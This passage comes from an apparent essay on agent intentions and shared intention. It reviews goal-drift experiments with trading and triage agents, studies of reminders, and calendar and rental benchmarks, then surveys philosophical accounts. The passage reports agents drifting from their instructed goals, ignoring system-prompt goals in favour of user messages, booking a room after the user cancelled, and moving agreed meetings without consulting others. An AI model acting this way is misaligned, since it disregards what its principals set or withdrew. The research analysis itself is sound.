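| Switching goals after a temporary phase of 32 steps | Most of the newer models, with low drift | Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude |
| Taking over from GPT-4o-mini after it should have switched | GPT-5.1 | The others, to varying degrees |

Ambiguous wording in the prompt caused part of the trouble. GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully when the prompt didn't explicitly mention shares the fund already owned, but it consistently recovered fully when the prompt did. An agent that keeps holding the wrong stocks may therefore be reading its instructions narrowly.

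The results also depended on the task. In a second simulation, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue, while reports of deaths and complaints about waiting times put it under pressure. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may have made recovery easier. A drift score does not measure irrationality, because an agent that starts to put the sickest patients first has drifted but may have had an excellent reason to do so.

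To keep or drop a plan for good reasons, an agent also has to know who is entitled to change it. Menon and colleagues tested this by giving agents a profit goal in the system prompt, then a user message telling them to minimise emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, but the Gemini models and Claude with thinking turned off usually followed the user. Models that were better at following the system prompt were not reliably better at resisting drift. Qwen3-235B, for example, came third on this test but was among the worst at recovering from another agent's drift.

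### A lost commitment or a continued pattern

Qwen3-235B had no earlier commitment of its own to profit when it took over the run, so it did not lose one by joining in another agent's drift. It received instructions to pursue one goal and a long record of an agent pursuing another. If the agent is the whole run rather than the model, it had already lost its goal before Qwen took over. In either case, the test measures whether a model can recover a goal.

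The model may simply have continued the pattern in the text. Arike and colleagues tested for this by replacing the agent's side of the temporary phase with random strings, while leaving the user's messages in place. Agents drifted more when there were more of these meaningless replies. When the researchers instead filled the same length with a single repeated token, most drift scores were much lower, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most correlations between drift in this test and in the original were not statistically significant.

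A much simpler task shows how strongly a model can follow its own record. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records and number each one. Without interference, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to a number in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. The instructions did ask it to count, so building on its last number was sensible, and Serval makes no claim about goals or intentions. But if an agent treats its past investments as the model treated its past numbers, one mistake could shape its decisions for the rest of the run.

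The newer models may instead have taken the transcript as evidence of what the fund wanted. A manager who inherits years of green investments, along with articles praising them, might think that the policy had changed and nobody had updated her instructions. An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding a note from the fund's owners saying that the earlier investments were a mistake. A model that had misjudged the policy should then change course, but one that was continuing a pattern might not.

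An agent can also look committed when it is only continuing a pattern. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent under direct pressure can keep to its goal by repeating what it did in the first few quarters. The newer models' near-perfect scores in that test are therefore weaker evidence of stability than they seem. Tests in which the agent has to change course are more informative, because copying its earlier behaviour would give the wrong result.

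### Carrying on after the goal is met

Menon and colleagues' switching test examines whether an agent stops pursuing a goal once it is achieved. The agent had to reduce the fund's emissions to below 100 million tonnes a quarter and then maximise profits. It had to check the figure itself, so an agent that kept reducing emissions might have failed to notice that it had reached the target, rather than stubbornly sticking to the old goal.

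Some transcripts rule out this explanation. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B reported that emissions were about 97 million tonnes, noted that this was below the target, and recommended the lowest-emission stock in order "to continue reducing emissions". In another run, which it had conducted from the start, it correctly said that it was now in the profit phase and identified two poor performers as "prime candidates for sale". But it kept them because nobody had told it to sell, even though its prompt had told it to put the entire budget, including earlier investments, into suitable stocks. Keeping them is better described as a failure of means-end coherence than as loyalty to the old goal.

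The researchers also tested whether agents would switch goals when, after 15 steps of maximising profits, the system prompt changed without announcement to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking and Qwen3-235B consistently kept maximising profits. With thinking, Claude usually switched, and in one run it described its earlier conduct as "the complete opposite of my mandate". It had followed its mandate until the researchers changed it, but it still identified a conflict between its conduct and its instructions and resolved it, much as the cyclist who has forgotten to stop at a shop turns round.

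None of these experiments includes a goal that becomes impossible. In PM-Bench, agents handled fewer than half of the tasks that users had cancelled or rescheduled, which is not encouraging. An experimenter could use the coding example to test impossible goals directly, by permanently shutting down the client during the migration and checking whether the agent drops the update and tells the other agent, or keeps trying to edit a program that nobody can use.

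### Reminders

A person who is likely to forget her plan can write herself a note. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied how reminders affect drift in conversations, using small and medium-sized open models. In one task a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while successive messages asked for a more casual style. In another it played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn the researchers compared its probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference:

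D = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

Here q(y) is the probability the model gives token y, p(y) is the probability GPT-4.1 gives it, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero if the two probabilities are equal for every token.

As conversations went on, the gap fluctuated around a stable level instead of continuing to grow, and that level differed from model to model. In the customer task, reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the average gap by 6 to 12 per cent. Another language model, acting as judge, also gave the customers' replies higher scores for fitting the goal.

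Dongre and colleagues explain the levelling off by a restoring force that pulls the model back when it has strayed. They estimated it by fitting a line to the change from each turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

A negative b means that a large gap tends to shrink. The gap stops changing at −a/b, which is about 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B (a = 29.2, b = −1.43). With reminders, this level fell to 17.6 for that model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

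A negative b is weak evidence that something corrects drift. Suppose the gap varies at random around 15, with no connection between one turn and the next. After a turn at 20, the expected change is −5, and after a turn at 10 it is +5, so the fitted line has a = 15 and b = −1. Llama-3.1-70B's values were almost the same, at 15.5 and −1.05, so its gap may have stayed level without any correction. A level gap can also be large, and an agent that departs from its goal early and stays about that far from it hasn't kept its plan.

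Serval's counting task shows more clearly how often an agent might need reminding. When he inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs. When he also stated the last correct number before each record, it never lost count. Neutral text of the same length didn't help. He also tried a single reminder after the first mistake. In 5 of the 15 runs that needed it, the model never got back to the right count, and in 4 others it recovered for at least five steps and then went wrong again.

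### Commitments held by a program

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) goes further and puts an ordinary program in charge of the agent's commitments. Language models propose goals, hypotheses and actions. The program accepts or rejects claims by checking predictions it recorded before the agent acted, and it maintains a plan that the acting model consults at each step.

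Arjmandi argues that goal drift covers at least two failures. In *binding drift*, the agent still has the intention, and the thing it concerns is still in the context, but the agent loses the connection between them. This would happen if the coding agent still planned to update the client but edited the wrong program. In *commitment drift*, the intention is missing from later contexts, as it would be if the coding agent's context no longer included the plan to update the client. Making the entry more prominent couldn't help then, because the entry would be gone.

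To separate them, Arjmandi could switch off either the stored plan or the part of the program that keeps goals linked to their objects. He tested the agent on an interactive game from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, with three runs for each setting. With the stored plan on, the agent abandoned none of its planned steps. With it off, the rate of abandonment was 1.00, the maximum, in the two runs where he could measure it, while binding errors stayed at zero. Switching off the links didn't produce binding errors either, because other code still checked where each action landed.

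The apparent collapse in the agent's commitment mainly shows that the program had been supplying that commitment. When the stored plan was off, the program computed in the background what the plan would have been and compared the agent's actions with it. The acting model never saw this plan, so it could hardly have abandoned it. The agent also completed no levels in any of Arjmandi's 52 runs, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping to these plans helped it.

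### Whose stability it is

People depend on outside help to keep their plans too. A woman who sets an alarm to take her medicine at nine still intends to take it, even if she would forget without the alarm. The alarm reminds her at the right time, but she still decides what to do, and if her doctor stops the prescription, she turns the alarm off or ignores it. A hospital patient may take a pill just as regularly because a nurse brings it every night, without having planned anything.

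The reminders in these experiments are more like the nurse, because researchers wrote them and chose when to send them. Serval's reminders also always contained the correct number. The experiments show that a model can use a statement of its goal or progress, but not that it would have arranged for one itself.

Arjmandi's program is harder to classify. If an agent is a model together with its scaffold and stored text, the program could be part of the agent, as Otto's notebook is part of Otto, and the agent as a whole would have the commitments even though the model lacks them. Holton likewise treats will-power as a separate faculty that holds a person to her resolutions. But something that holds an agent to its plan whatever happens gives it only persistence. Arjmandi's program does reject hypotheses when their predictions fail, so it isn't completely rigid. His abandonment score, however,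 counts only how often the agent leaves the plan, whether for good reasons or bad ones.

We can test whether an agent uses reminders as the woman uses her alarm by letting a reminder go out of date. Suppose the user cancels the client update, but the scaffold keeps inserting "update the client after the migration" before every call. An agent that responds to reasons should disregard the reminder, and delete it if it can. An agent that updates the client anyway is just following its reminders, even if it kept to the plan faithfully while the plan was still good.

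## Do existing plans limit which further plans agents consider?

A reminder can get an agent to carry out a plan without the plan affecting anything else the agent does. Suppose an agent handles calls for a small firm with only one phone line, and agrees in the morning to call a supplier at 3 pm. If it intends to make that call, it should not offer 3 pm to a customer who asks for a time to talk, though it should still treat 4 pm as open. It should also make sure that it has the supplier's number and that something will start it running again at 3 pm. Otherwise, its agreement will be like the empty promises that Tang and colleagues studied.

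Filtering is the best way to tell an intention from a goal or a forecast, because goals and forecasts can also be stable, and goals can also guide action. If the agent only had the goal of talking to the supplier, it could offer 3 pm to the customer too and take whichever call came through, as Bratman's player aimed at both targets. If it only forecast that it would call the supplier at 3 pm, it could offer the customer that time and then lower its estimate that the supplier call would happen, and its forecasts would still be consistent. An agent that intends to call the supplier at 3 pm has to rule out calling the customer then or reopen its plan. If the customer has an emergency, the agent should move the supplier call rather than agree to both.

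The single telephone line matters because a scaffold can often run several copies of an agent at once. An agent may therefore be able to attend two meetings at the same hour, which a person can't do, so an experimenter has to make sure that the options conflict for the agent.

An agent's plans can also be consistent even if the agent did nothing to make them so. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) distinguishes things that a theory describes from agents that try to follow it. A baker's theory may predict how dough will rise, but the dough isn't trying to conform to the theory. Butterfill adds that people could adopt the norm of agglomeration as an ideal even if philosophers are right to reject it. Experimenters can therefore test whether agents follow such a norm without settling whether it is correct.

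### Unity of purpose

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2025) thinks that something must keep an agent's goals from undermining one another. *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* compares two ways of deciding whether an AI system is an agent. Instrumentalists, such as Dennett, look for a pattern of behaviour that makes sense as the pursuit of goals. Behaviour that keeps undoing itself doesn't fit such a pattern, so they already require some coherence. Realists look for internal representations of goals and the computations that use them. A system could have several genuine representations of this kind that lead it to act in conflicting ways.

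A 2026 summary of Shea's *Representation and Agency* gives the example of a man at a buffet who wants both food and his friends' good opinion. If he holds back for the sake of his friends and then gorges himself a moment later, he achieves neither goal very well, however cleverly he calculates at each moment. He needs a fairly stable way of weighing the two goals. Shea concludes that a realist account of agency should include mechanisms for consistency and unity of purpose, and that existing accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked them. He treats agency as a matter of degree, and thinks a system needs these mechanisms more as it gets better at pursuing goals, because it then has more ways to undermine itself.

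This is a plausible addition to the realist's account. Researchers who find features for both "rabbit" and "habit" in a model still have to explain what, if anything, makes it settle on one. But an agent could meet Shea's requirement without filtering. Suppose the telephone agent always values the supplier call at 6 points and compares every new request with it. It will turn down a customer request worth 5 points and drop the supplier call for one worth 7. Its weighing is stable, but it has never treated the 3 pm slot as settled. Filtering is a more specific way of achieving unity, and it saves the agent from weighing every request.

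Shea says engineers can supply coherence through a system's architecture or through training. *PEARL* (2026) found that language-model agents were weak at inferring a user's priorities and retaining them over a long series of calendar conflicts, and proposes training them with reinforcement learning to improve this. Such training could produce the stable weighing that Shea describes. It is less clear that it would produce filtering, because each round of the test presents the agent with events that already conflict. The agent has to choose between them, but doesn't have to notice the conflict or keep a rival event off its list of options.

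### When the scaffold does the filtering

Some calendar assistants get their coherence from the architecture. In *ScheduleMe* (Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues, 2025), a central agent supervises several specialised ones and helps to resolve conflicts. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary program does much of this job. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots and have to arrange five meetings, one at a time, each involving three of the agents. The agents exchange messages, and then each participant submits a batch of changes to its own calendar.

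The prompt forbids double-booking, and the program rejects any batch that puts a meeting in an occupied slot, unless the same batch moves the existing event elsewhere. The agent gets a description of the conflict and can try again, but if its retries run out, the program discards the batch. A calendar without double bookings is therefore no evidence that the agent filtered its options. The logs record every rejected batch, and counting them would give better evidence of whether it did.

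The check also lets an agent make room by moving something it has already agreed to. In 504 games with teams of identical models, Zou and colleagues found that agents moved an earlier meeting without coordinating with the other participants 74 times. Qwen 3.6 Plus made 33 of these moves. In one game, moving a single meeting led to three failed rounds in a row.

Moving a meeting isn't always a mistake. When some errands were expensive to move, the best schedule sometimes required agents to move an earlier meeting instead, and an agent with an intention should be able to reconsider it. One of the simple programs that Zou and colleagues used for comparison has an explicit rule for this, much like the filter override in the 1988 design. It moves an old meeting M₂ to make room for a new meeting M₁ only if

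Δ(M₂) < Δ(M₁)

Here Δ is the difficulty of rearranging a meeting, summed over its other participants. In these runs every meeting had two other participants, each counted as 1, so Δ was always 2 and the rule never allowed a move. Another program, which treats all agreed meetings as fixed, still scheduled every meeting in the main set of games. Its participants disclosed the cost of every slot, which the language-model agents were told not to do. But its success shows that the agents could have completed these games without reopening any agreement.

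### Renting out the same tent

An environment without such a check is a better test of filtering. In *OutfitterBench*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated shop that rents out camping equipment. The design draws on the paper by Bratman, Israel and Pollack. Over 200 days, an agent receives about 1,100 reservation requests, as well as walk-in customers. The program records each booking the agent confirms but doesn't check whether the equipment will be available. The agent itself has to keep its later decisions compatible with the booking.

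Checking whether a new plan is compatible with existing ones takes some reasoning. Suppose a customer has booked the shop's only tent from Friday. Equipment needs cleaning after each rental, so it becomes available no earlier than the day after its return. An agent that filters well should refuse another rental that ends on Friday, because the tent would not be ready until Saturday at the earliest. It should still consider a rental that ends on Wednesday, which leaves a day to spare.

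Huang and colleagues tested seven models, each in two simulated seasons. Some agents repeatedly scheduled equipment without leaving time for its return and cleaning, and made new decisions that conflicted with bookings they had already accepted. Stronger agents sometimes overlooked other bookings when they arranged supplies several days ahead. Agents also made the opposite error, protecting bookings with limits so strict that they excluded rentals that would have fitted. Only the best agent did better than a simple rule-following program in both seasons.

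These are the closest results to a test of filtering, but a conflict between two bookings can have several causes. An agent may wrongly believe the tent will be ready on Friday, in which case its plans may be consistent with its beliefs. False beliefs can't explain every conflict, because Huang and colleagues found that some agents inconsistently applied constraints they knew about. Memory may also contribute, since each simulated day begins with a fresh session and the agent has to rely on business records and its own notes. An agent may also break a booking deliberately, because the rules let it cancel and pay compensation. Filtering would fail most clearly if an agent knew the tent wouldn't be ready, rented it out anyway, and neither cancelled nor changed the booking.

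### Plans that contradict each other

An agent can also adopt a new plan that conflicts with an old one and then carry out the old one. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an assistant in a team chat has promised to do a task once a condition is met, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. In some runs, the person who asked for the room then cancels the request. When it had no policy on cancellations, Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69 per cent of these runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation with a reply such as "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", and booked the room a few turns later when the agenda was final. GPT-6.1 Sol and the larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this.

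To find out why models acted on cancelled promises, Wei and colleagues gave some of them extra information. Telling them who was entitled to cancel the promise, or to whom they owed it, did little, but a record of whether the promise was still in force helped. When the agents kept such a ledger themselves, the error disappeared in four of the five models tested. The smaller models seem to have lost track of the new plan rather than judged that the old one should prevail. A ledger that the agent keeps is more like the woman's alarm than the nurse's visits, because the agent has to update it when the situation changes.

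*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) reports much worse consistency in long interactive stories, where even the best models met fewer than 14 per cent of their commitments. It suggests that models have to reconstruct the state of the story from the conversation at every turn and tend to give way when a player contradicts an established fact. But consistency in a story is mostly about what is true in it, and a storyteller can contradict an earlier scene without abandoning a plan. The weak overlap between coding agents' task lists and their prose plans isn't good evidence of contradiction either.

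### Whose answer it is

Few experiments test filtering directly. Most of those above count conflicts in what agents do, but don't compare the options an agent considers with and without a plan. They also don't show whether an agent responds to a plan because it has adopted the plan or because the plan's text is in its context.

An experiment on factual questions comes closer to separating these explanations. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and then asked for a final answer. In some runs the model could see its original answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

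| What the researchers told Gemma 3 12B about the original answer | Changed when visible | Changed when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| It was the model's own | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| It came from another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Seeing the original answer made Gemma much less likely to change it, but only if Gemma treated the answer as its own. Copying alone doesn't explain this, because in an easier task, when the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one, Gemma usually corrected it.

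Kumaran and colleagues consider the preference irrational, which is fair for factual answers, since another model of similar size should be about as reliable. The same preference could be reasonable for plans. If I have decided to call the supplier at 3 pm, I have a reason not to reconsider that I wouldn't have if I had found the idea on somebody else's list. The experiment shows that a label can change how a model treats a piece of text, but it doesn't show whether plans limit which further plans a model considers, because an answer about latitude doesn't rule out any plans.

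### An experiment on ownership

The same comparison could test filtering. The telephone agent writes a plan for the day, and the experimenter keeps the runs in which it decides to call the supplier at 3 pm. She then continues each run in three versions. The first leaves the entry for the call unchanged, the second removes it and any other mention of the call, and the third labels it as the work of a previous agent that handled the line and has stopped running. In every version, the line is free at 3 pm and nobody has told the supplier to expect a call, since a promise would be a separate reason to keep the hour free.

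A customer now asks for two possible times for a call that afternoon. The customer shouldn't mention the supplier, because the agent might take that as an instruction to cancel, and several of Wei et al.'s models dropped a promise when a colleague told them to. The experimenter counts how often the agent offers 3 pm. The counts below are invented.

| Entry for the 3 pm call | Runs in 100 offering 3 pm, if any text constrains the agent | Runs in 100 offering 3 pm, if its own commitment does |
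|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 12 | 12 |
| Absent | 45 | 45 |
| Another agent's | 14 | 41 |

If the counts were 12 offers with the agent's own entry, 45 with no entry and 14 with the other agent's entry, the agent's own entry would prevent 33 offers and the other agent's would prevent 31. Ownership would make a difference of only two runs in 100, which could easily be chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −7 to 11). This would suggest that any text in the context constrains the agent, rather than its own commitment in particular. An experimenter who compared only the first two counts might mistake the effect for commitment.

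Counts of 12, 45 and 41 would favour commitment, because the agent would be ruling out 3 pm mainly when it had made the plan itself. The agent should also still offer times such as 4 pm. Otherwise, the entry may just be making it reluctant to offer any time. In a further set of runs, the customer could have an emergency and be free only at 3 pm. An agent with a stable plan should then move the supplier call. Refusing to move it would show that the plan was rigid. The agent might also keep both calls at 3 pm, in which case its filter would have failed.

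One objection is that an agent might adopt the other agent's plan as soon as it reads it, like the new employee who takes over her predecessor's list. A count of 14 could then reflect a new commitment rather than the effect of the text alone. To check this, the experimenter could add a version in which the entry comes from another firm's list, included in the context as an example of how to lay out a plan. The agent would have no reason to adopt the call in that entry, so if it still avoided 3 pm, the text itself would be the better explanation.

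## Does shared intention need individual intentions this strong?

Suppose the experiment on ownership shows that the telephone agent's own plans limit its options no more than anyone else's text does. On Bratman's theory, it would then be doubtful whether the agent has future-directed intentions. Two such agents might still be able to share an intention, because Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient. Other philosophers require less of each participant, or something different.

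Two coding agents are moving a web service to a new database. The database agent changes the database, the client agent changes the client, and each has the entry "we ship the migration by Friday" on its own task list. The word "we" gives these entries joint content, which "update the client after the migration" lacked. But the user may simply have pasted the same line into both lists, so the matching text leaves several conclusions open:

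- The agents share no intention. Each may still intend to do its own work, like two strangers walking down Fifth Avenue at the same pace.
- They share an intention of a weaker kind, which doesn't require plans as stable or as exclusive as Bratman's.
- Something coordinates their work although neither agent intends anything, as a scheduling program might coordinate two machines in a factory.

### Asking what is best for us

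Young children seem to cooperate intentionally well before they can reason about what other people believe and intend. *Framing Joint Action* (Pacherie 2011) argues that Bratman's account demands too much cognitive sophistication, and that the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's rival account builds in more norms than it needs. Pacherie's alternative, which *Intentional joint agency* (2013) calls shared intention "lite", draws on Michael Bacharach's theory of team reasoning. A team reasoner asks what is best for the group and then does her part in it, whereas a player in standard game theory asks what is best for herself, given what the others do.

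Suppose the two coding agents need to use the same date format. The result is worth 10 points if both use the new format, 5 if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. An agent that expects the other to use the old format does best to use it too, so individual reasoning can leave them with only 5 points. A team reasoner ranks the combinations, finds that the best is for both to use the new format, and does its part by using it.

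*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* explains that the theory also has to cover players' beliefs about whether the others will identify with the group. Suppose the other agent identifies with the group with probability w, and otherwise keeps the old format. The average result is 10w if team reasoners adopt the new format and 5 if they keep the old one, so the new format is the better policy only if w is more than one half.

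On this account, each participant must see the situation as a problem for the group, identify with the group, expect that enough of the others will do the same, and intend its own part. It needn't have intentions about the others' intentions. Its own intention may not have to last either, since an agent that started afresh every morning could work out its part again if it still saw the problem as the group's.

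Bratman can accept much of this. Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, argues that Bratman's theory doesn't capture the "agency transformation" that team reasoning requires, but that Bratman may be able to accept this result. Children may reach joint action in another way.

A planning theorist can also point to cases where team reasoning gives no answer. Suppose there are two new formats, each worth 10 points if both agents use it. The formats tie, so if each agent picks at random, they will match half the time and average 5 points. They can get the full 10 if the client agent picks one, says so and sticks to it, but then the database agent is relying on the client agent's plan to last. *Intentional joint agency* grants that the lite version has limitations, and suggests that these may help explain why people sometimes need other routes to shared intention.

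### Acting together without planning ahead

Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, asks what agents could do together if they couldn't plan for the future at all. He thinks small children, many animals and adults with certain neurological disorders are plausibly like this. To answer his question, he imagines a series of creatures, each with more mental capacities than the one before.

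| What is new in the creature | What two of them can do |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires, but no desires about how others behave | Act side by side, each suiting itself |
| Desires about how others behave | Want both to take part, and sometimes help each other to do so |
| Beliefs and desires about others' minds | Want each other to take part willingly, and adjust to what the other wants |
| Volitions, which are decisions to act now or very soon | Do all of this more dependably |

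Creatures with desires about one another's minds come close to meeting Bratman's conditions. When two of them walk together, each most wants both of them to walk, wants each to continue only while the other willingly does, and wants neither to do anything that conflicts with what the other most wants. Both correctly believe all this about each other. They can bargain over how to go on, but they can't plan together, as they would need to do to organise a party.

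Asarnow doesn't think this disqualifies them, and he cites one of Bratman's own examples. Two people meet by chance on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street and chat as they walk, until one of them turns off at 59th. They have walked together, though neither was disposed to plan anything with the other. Asarnow concludes that if a brief, spontaneous walk like this is shared agency for planners, it is also shared agency for non-planners.

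The objection closest to Bratman's theory is that such a walk is precarious, because the creatures' desires merely happen to last and lead to action, whereas an intention's role includes doing both. Asarnow replies that people often fail to act on their intentions and can still go for walks together. He also introduces volitions to deal with the objection. A creature that decides to walk now will normally walk, and it would be irrational to decide otherwise if it reconsidered with the same beliefs and desires. But a volition doesn't filter out alternatives, since the creature can still attend to them.

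Bratman's view of rationality suggests a further reply. He understands accepting a norm, roughly, as having a general intention to conform to it. If he is right, a creature that accepts norms for its volitions already has an intention of the kind it was assumed to lack. Asarnow doubts that accepting a norm requires such an intention.

Even if Asarnow is right about that, his conclusion covers only temporary activities. Two coding agents repairing a failing test together might qualify, but shipping by Friday requires coordination over several days. His account also relies heavily on desires, and Shanahan denies that language-model agents have them. Someone who doubts that these agents have intentions may therefore find it no easier to accept that they have what his account requires instead.

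### A plan that neither agent has adopted

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, asks for even less. On this analysis, people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan, and the plan helps to explain why they *jointly* conform to it. A plan of action is a description that has three parts:

P = ⟨A, G, h⟩

- A is a set of actions: migrate the data, update the client, switch the service over.
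- G is a set of purposes: the service runs on the new database by Friday.
- h represents how the actions depend on one another: the switch has to come after the other two.

People can act together without any participant intending the whole activity. Salomone-Sehr imagines a ballet company of narcissists, each of whom would happily perform alone if the others didn't turn up. An authoritarian choreographer has designed the ballet, and each dancer intends only to stick to her own role. The dancers perform together, although only the choreographer intends to stage the ballet.

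The plan must explain why they both conform to it, which rules out coincidences, such as two people who happen to clean up the same beach on the same day. The requirement also has to rule out some accidents in which the plan plays a part. In one example, a mother plans for her son and daughter to clean their rooms and mentions this to their father. Her remark gives him the idea of making the son clean his room as a punishment, and the daughter copies her brother. The mother's plan caused both children to do what it describes, but not in the way she planned, so they aren't carrying it out together. Something similar could happen with the coding agents if the migration breaks the client and the client agent updates the client only because a test has failed. The entry about Friday would then have led to the update, but not in the way planned.

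A common plan doesn't even need a planner. Passengers leaving a packed subway car speed up and slow down until they all move at the same pace, then keep to it because anyone who doesn't will bump into somebody. Salomone-Sehr counts this pace as a simple plan selected through trial and error.

Each participant must still act intentionally, but their intention may have little to do with the plan. Commuters who follow footprint stickers through a station may intend only to step on the stickers. The analysis excludes honeybees because they don't seem capable of the relevant sort of intentional behaviour, although Salomone-Sehr suggests that a similar account could explain how a plan coordinates their behaviour. Language-model agents may or may not meet this condition. If the client agent at least intends to edit the file it is editing, the two agents may be acting together without a shared intention.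 If it intends nothing, they are more like the honeybees, and the analysis would not cover them.

Salomone-Sehr notes that Bratman seems open to shared activity that doesn't arise from shared intention. Bratman can therefore agree that the dancers perform together and still explain what they lack. If one falls ill, the others have no reason of their own to help her or change their steps. A database agent with the same attitude would switch the service over on Friday whether or not the client was ready.

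### Commitments that neither can cancel alone

Gilbert thinks that theories built from each person's own intentions look in the wrong place. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, imagines Alice asking Ben what he is doing this afternoon. He gestures towards Celia and says that they are going shopping. If Alice replied that Ben intends to go shopping and so does Celia, he might irritably correct her, because he was talking about what *they* intend. On Gilbert's account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend, as a body, to do something. She argues for three criteria:

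- **Disjunction:** people can share an intention without having personal intentions to match.
- **Concurrence:** no participant can change or cancel the shared intention without the others' agreement.
- **Obligation:** each participant owes it to the others to do her part, and they may rebuke her if she doesn't.

This joint commitment is different from commitment in Bratman's sense, which only requires that one agent be settled on an option. Suppose that on Wednesday each coding agent gives up on shipping by Friday without telling the other. Bratman's conditions are no longer met, because neither agent intends that they ship by then. If they had made a joint commitment, Gilbert would say that they still share the intention.

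According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her account still requires each individual to openly express readiness to be jointly committed. A coding agent can write "agreed", but whether this expresses readiness is as disputed as whether its task list expresses an intention. Critics also suspect that the account is circular, since expressing readiness to one another seems to be a joint action itself.

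Bratman accepts that obligations usually accompany shared intentions, but denies that they are essential. Where they exist, he explains them by a moral principle that people should live up to expectations they have intentionally created. In his counterexample, a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village together. The pillager isn't entitled to complain that the plunderer is slacking, because neither of them should be raiding the village. Gilbert answers that the plunderer does have an obligation to the pillager, but not a moral one.

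Bratman also replies more generally that if a theory can explain small-scale joint action using only what individual planners already have, there is a presumption against adding anything fundamentally new. Butterfill reports his objection that the capacity to create joint commitments goes beyond the capacities involved in individual agency. This is a good reason to prefer Bratman's theory for human beings, but it has less force for language-model agents, because whether they are individual planners is the point in dispute.

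### Following a recipe

Butterfill doubts that any one of these approaches has to be correct for every case. Besides the reductive strategy, which Bratman follows, he considers one that treats a shared intention as a single intention that two people have, as siblings share a parent. Another strategy attributes the intention to a further subject that the people make up, as protesters can make up a barrier that remains when one leaves and another takes her place.

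Butterfill argues that people could deliberately follow any of these theories. Two people with a pile of dirty dishes might read Bratman's book, form the intentions he describes, and write them down to keep track. Another pair might decide which preferences to attribute to themselves as a unit, rank the ways of dividing the work by those preferences, and each do their part of the best division. They could then act on a preference that neither has personally. Butterfill considers it reasonable to accept that a theory could be true of people if trying to follow it affects what they think and do, and nothing else counts against the theory.

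An engineer could put any of these recipes into the coding agents' prompts. The agents would then need the attitudes the recipe describes, or at least an aim of following it that affects what they do. Copying the recipe into their notes and working exactly as before wouldn't be enough. Even if the recipe changed their behaviour, that wouldn't show that they have a perspective of their own, which Butterfill's argument assumes people have.

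Bratman's presumption against novelty doesn't defeat this argument, because Butterfill thinks none of the strategies requires anything fundamentally new. A better reply is that two people who follow a recipe together may need a shared intention to follow it. Butterfill accepts this possibility, which would mean that some shared intentions don't come from recipes.

### Three changes to the Friday plan

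Suppose the coding agents have whatever each account requires. An experimenter then deletes the client agent's entry, has the user cancel the migration, or has the client agent report that it can't finish by Friday. Butterfill's verdict would depend on which recipe the agents were following, but the other accounts' verdicts can be compared directly.

| Account | Entry deleted | User cancels | Client agent reports failure |
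|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | The intention is still shared if the client agent has kept its own | It ends when either agent drops its intention | They can't rationally go on intending to ship by Friday, and should replan together |
| Pacherie | It is still shared if the client agent sees the work as the pair's and can work out its part | The best option for the pair is now to stop | The best option for the pair is now to wait |
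| Asarnow | They can go on working together for now | They stop if they no longer want to continue | They can stop together, but can't plan for a new date |
| Salomone-Sehr | They still act together if the plan keeps them in line by another route | They still act together if the plan leads both to carry on | They depart from the plan unless it includes a fallback |
| Gilbert | The intention is still shared | It is still shared until both agree to drop it | It is still shared, and the client agent can't withdraw alone |

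Deleting the entry may not remove the client agent's intention. A woman who loses her diary can still intend to go to the dentist, and the client agent may have the same plan in its notes or be able to recover it from the user's request. A harder experiment could remove the notes and the request too. If the client agent then did nothing until a test failed, the agents might still finish by Friday, but on Salomone-Sehr's account they would no longer be acting together.

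Gilbert's account oddly implies that a user who cancels the migration can't, strictly speaking, release the agents from their joint commitment, because she isn't a party to it. Gilbert could reply that the agents can agree to stop, or that they committed themselves only for as long as the user wanted the migration. Salomone-Sehr's account oddly implies that the agents are still acting together if both ignore the cancellation and keep following the plan, since people often do their parts in plans that make no sense. Bratman's account better fits the practical question of whether the agents should stop, because an intention that responds to reasons should lapse when the user no longer wants the work done.

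The client agent's report of failure is the most informative change, because it forces the database agent to choose what to do next. If the database agent cares only about its own role, it may finish its part and switch the service over, leaving customers with a client that doesn't work. An agent that reasons for the pair will hold back, and so will one that wants to avoid getting in its partner's way. An agent with a shared intention in Bratman's sense should also help with the client or agree on a new date, say Monday, and then turn down other work that would prevent the switch that day.

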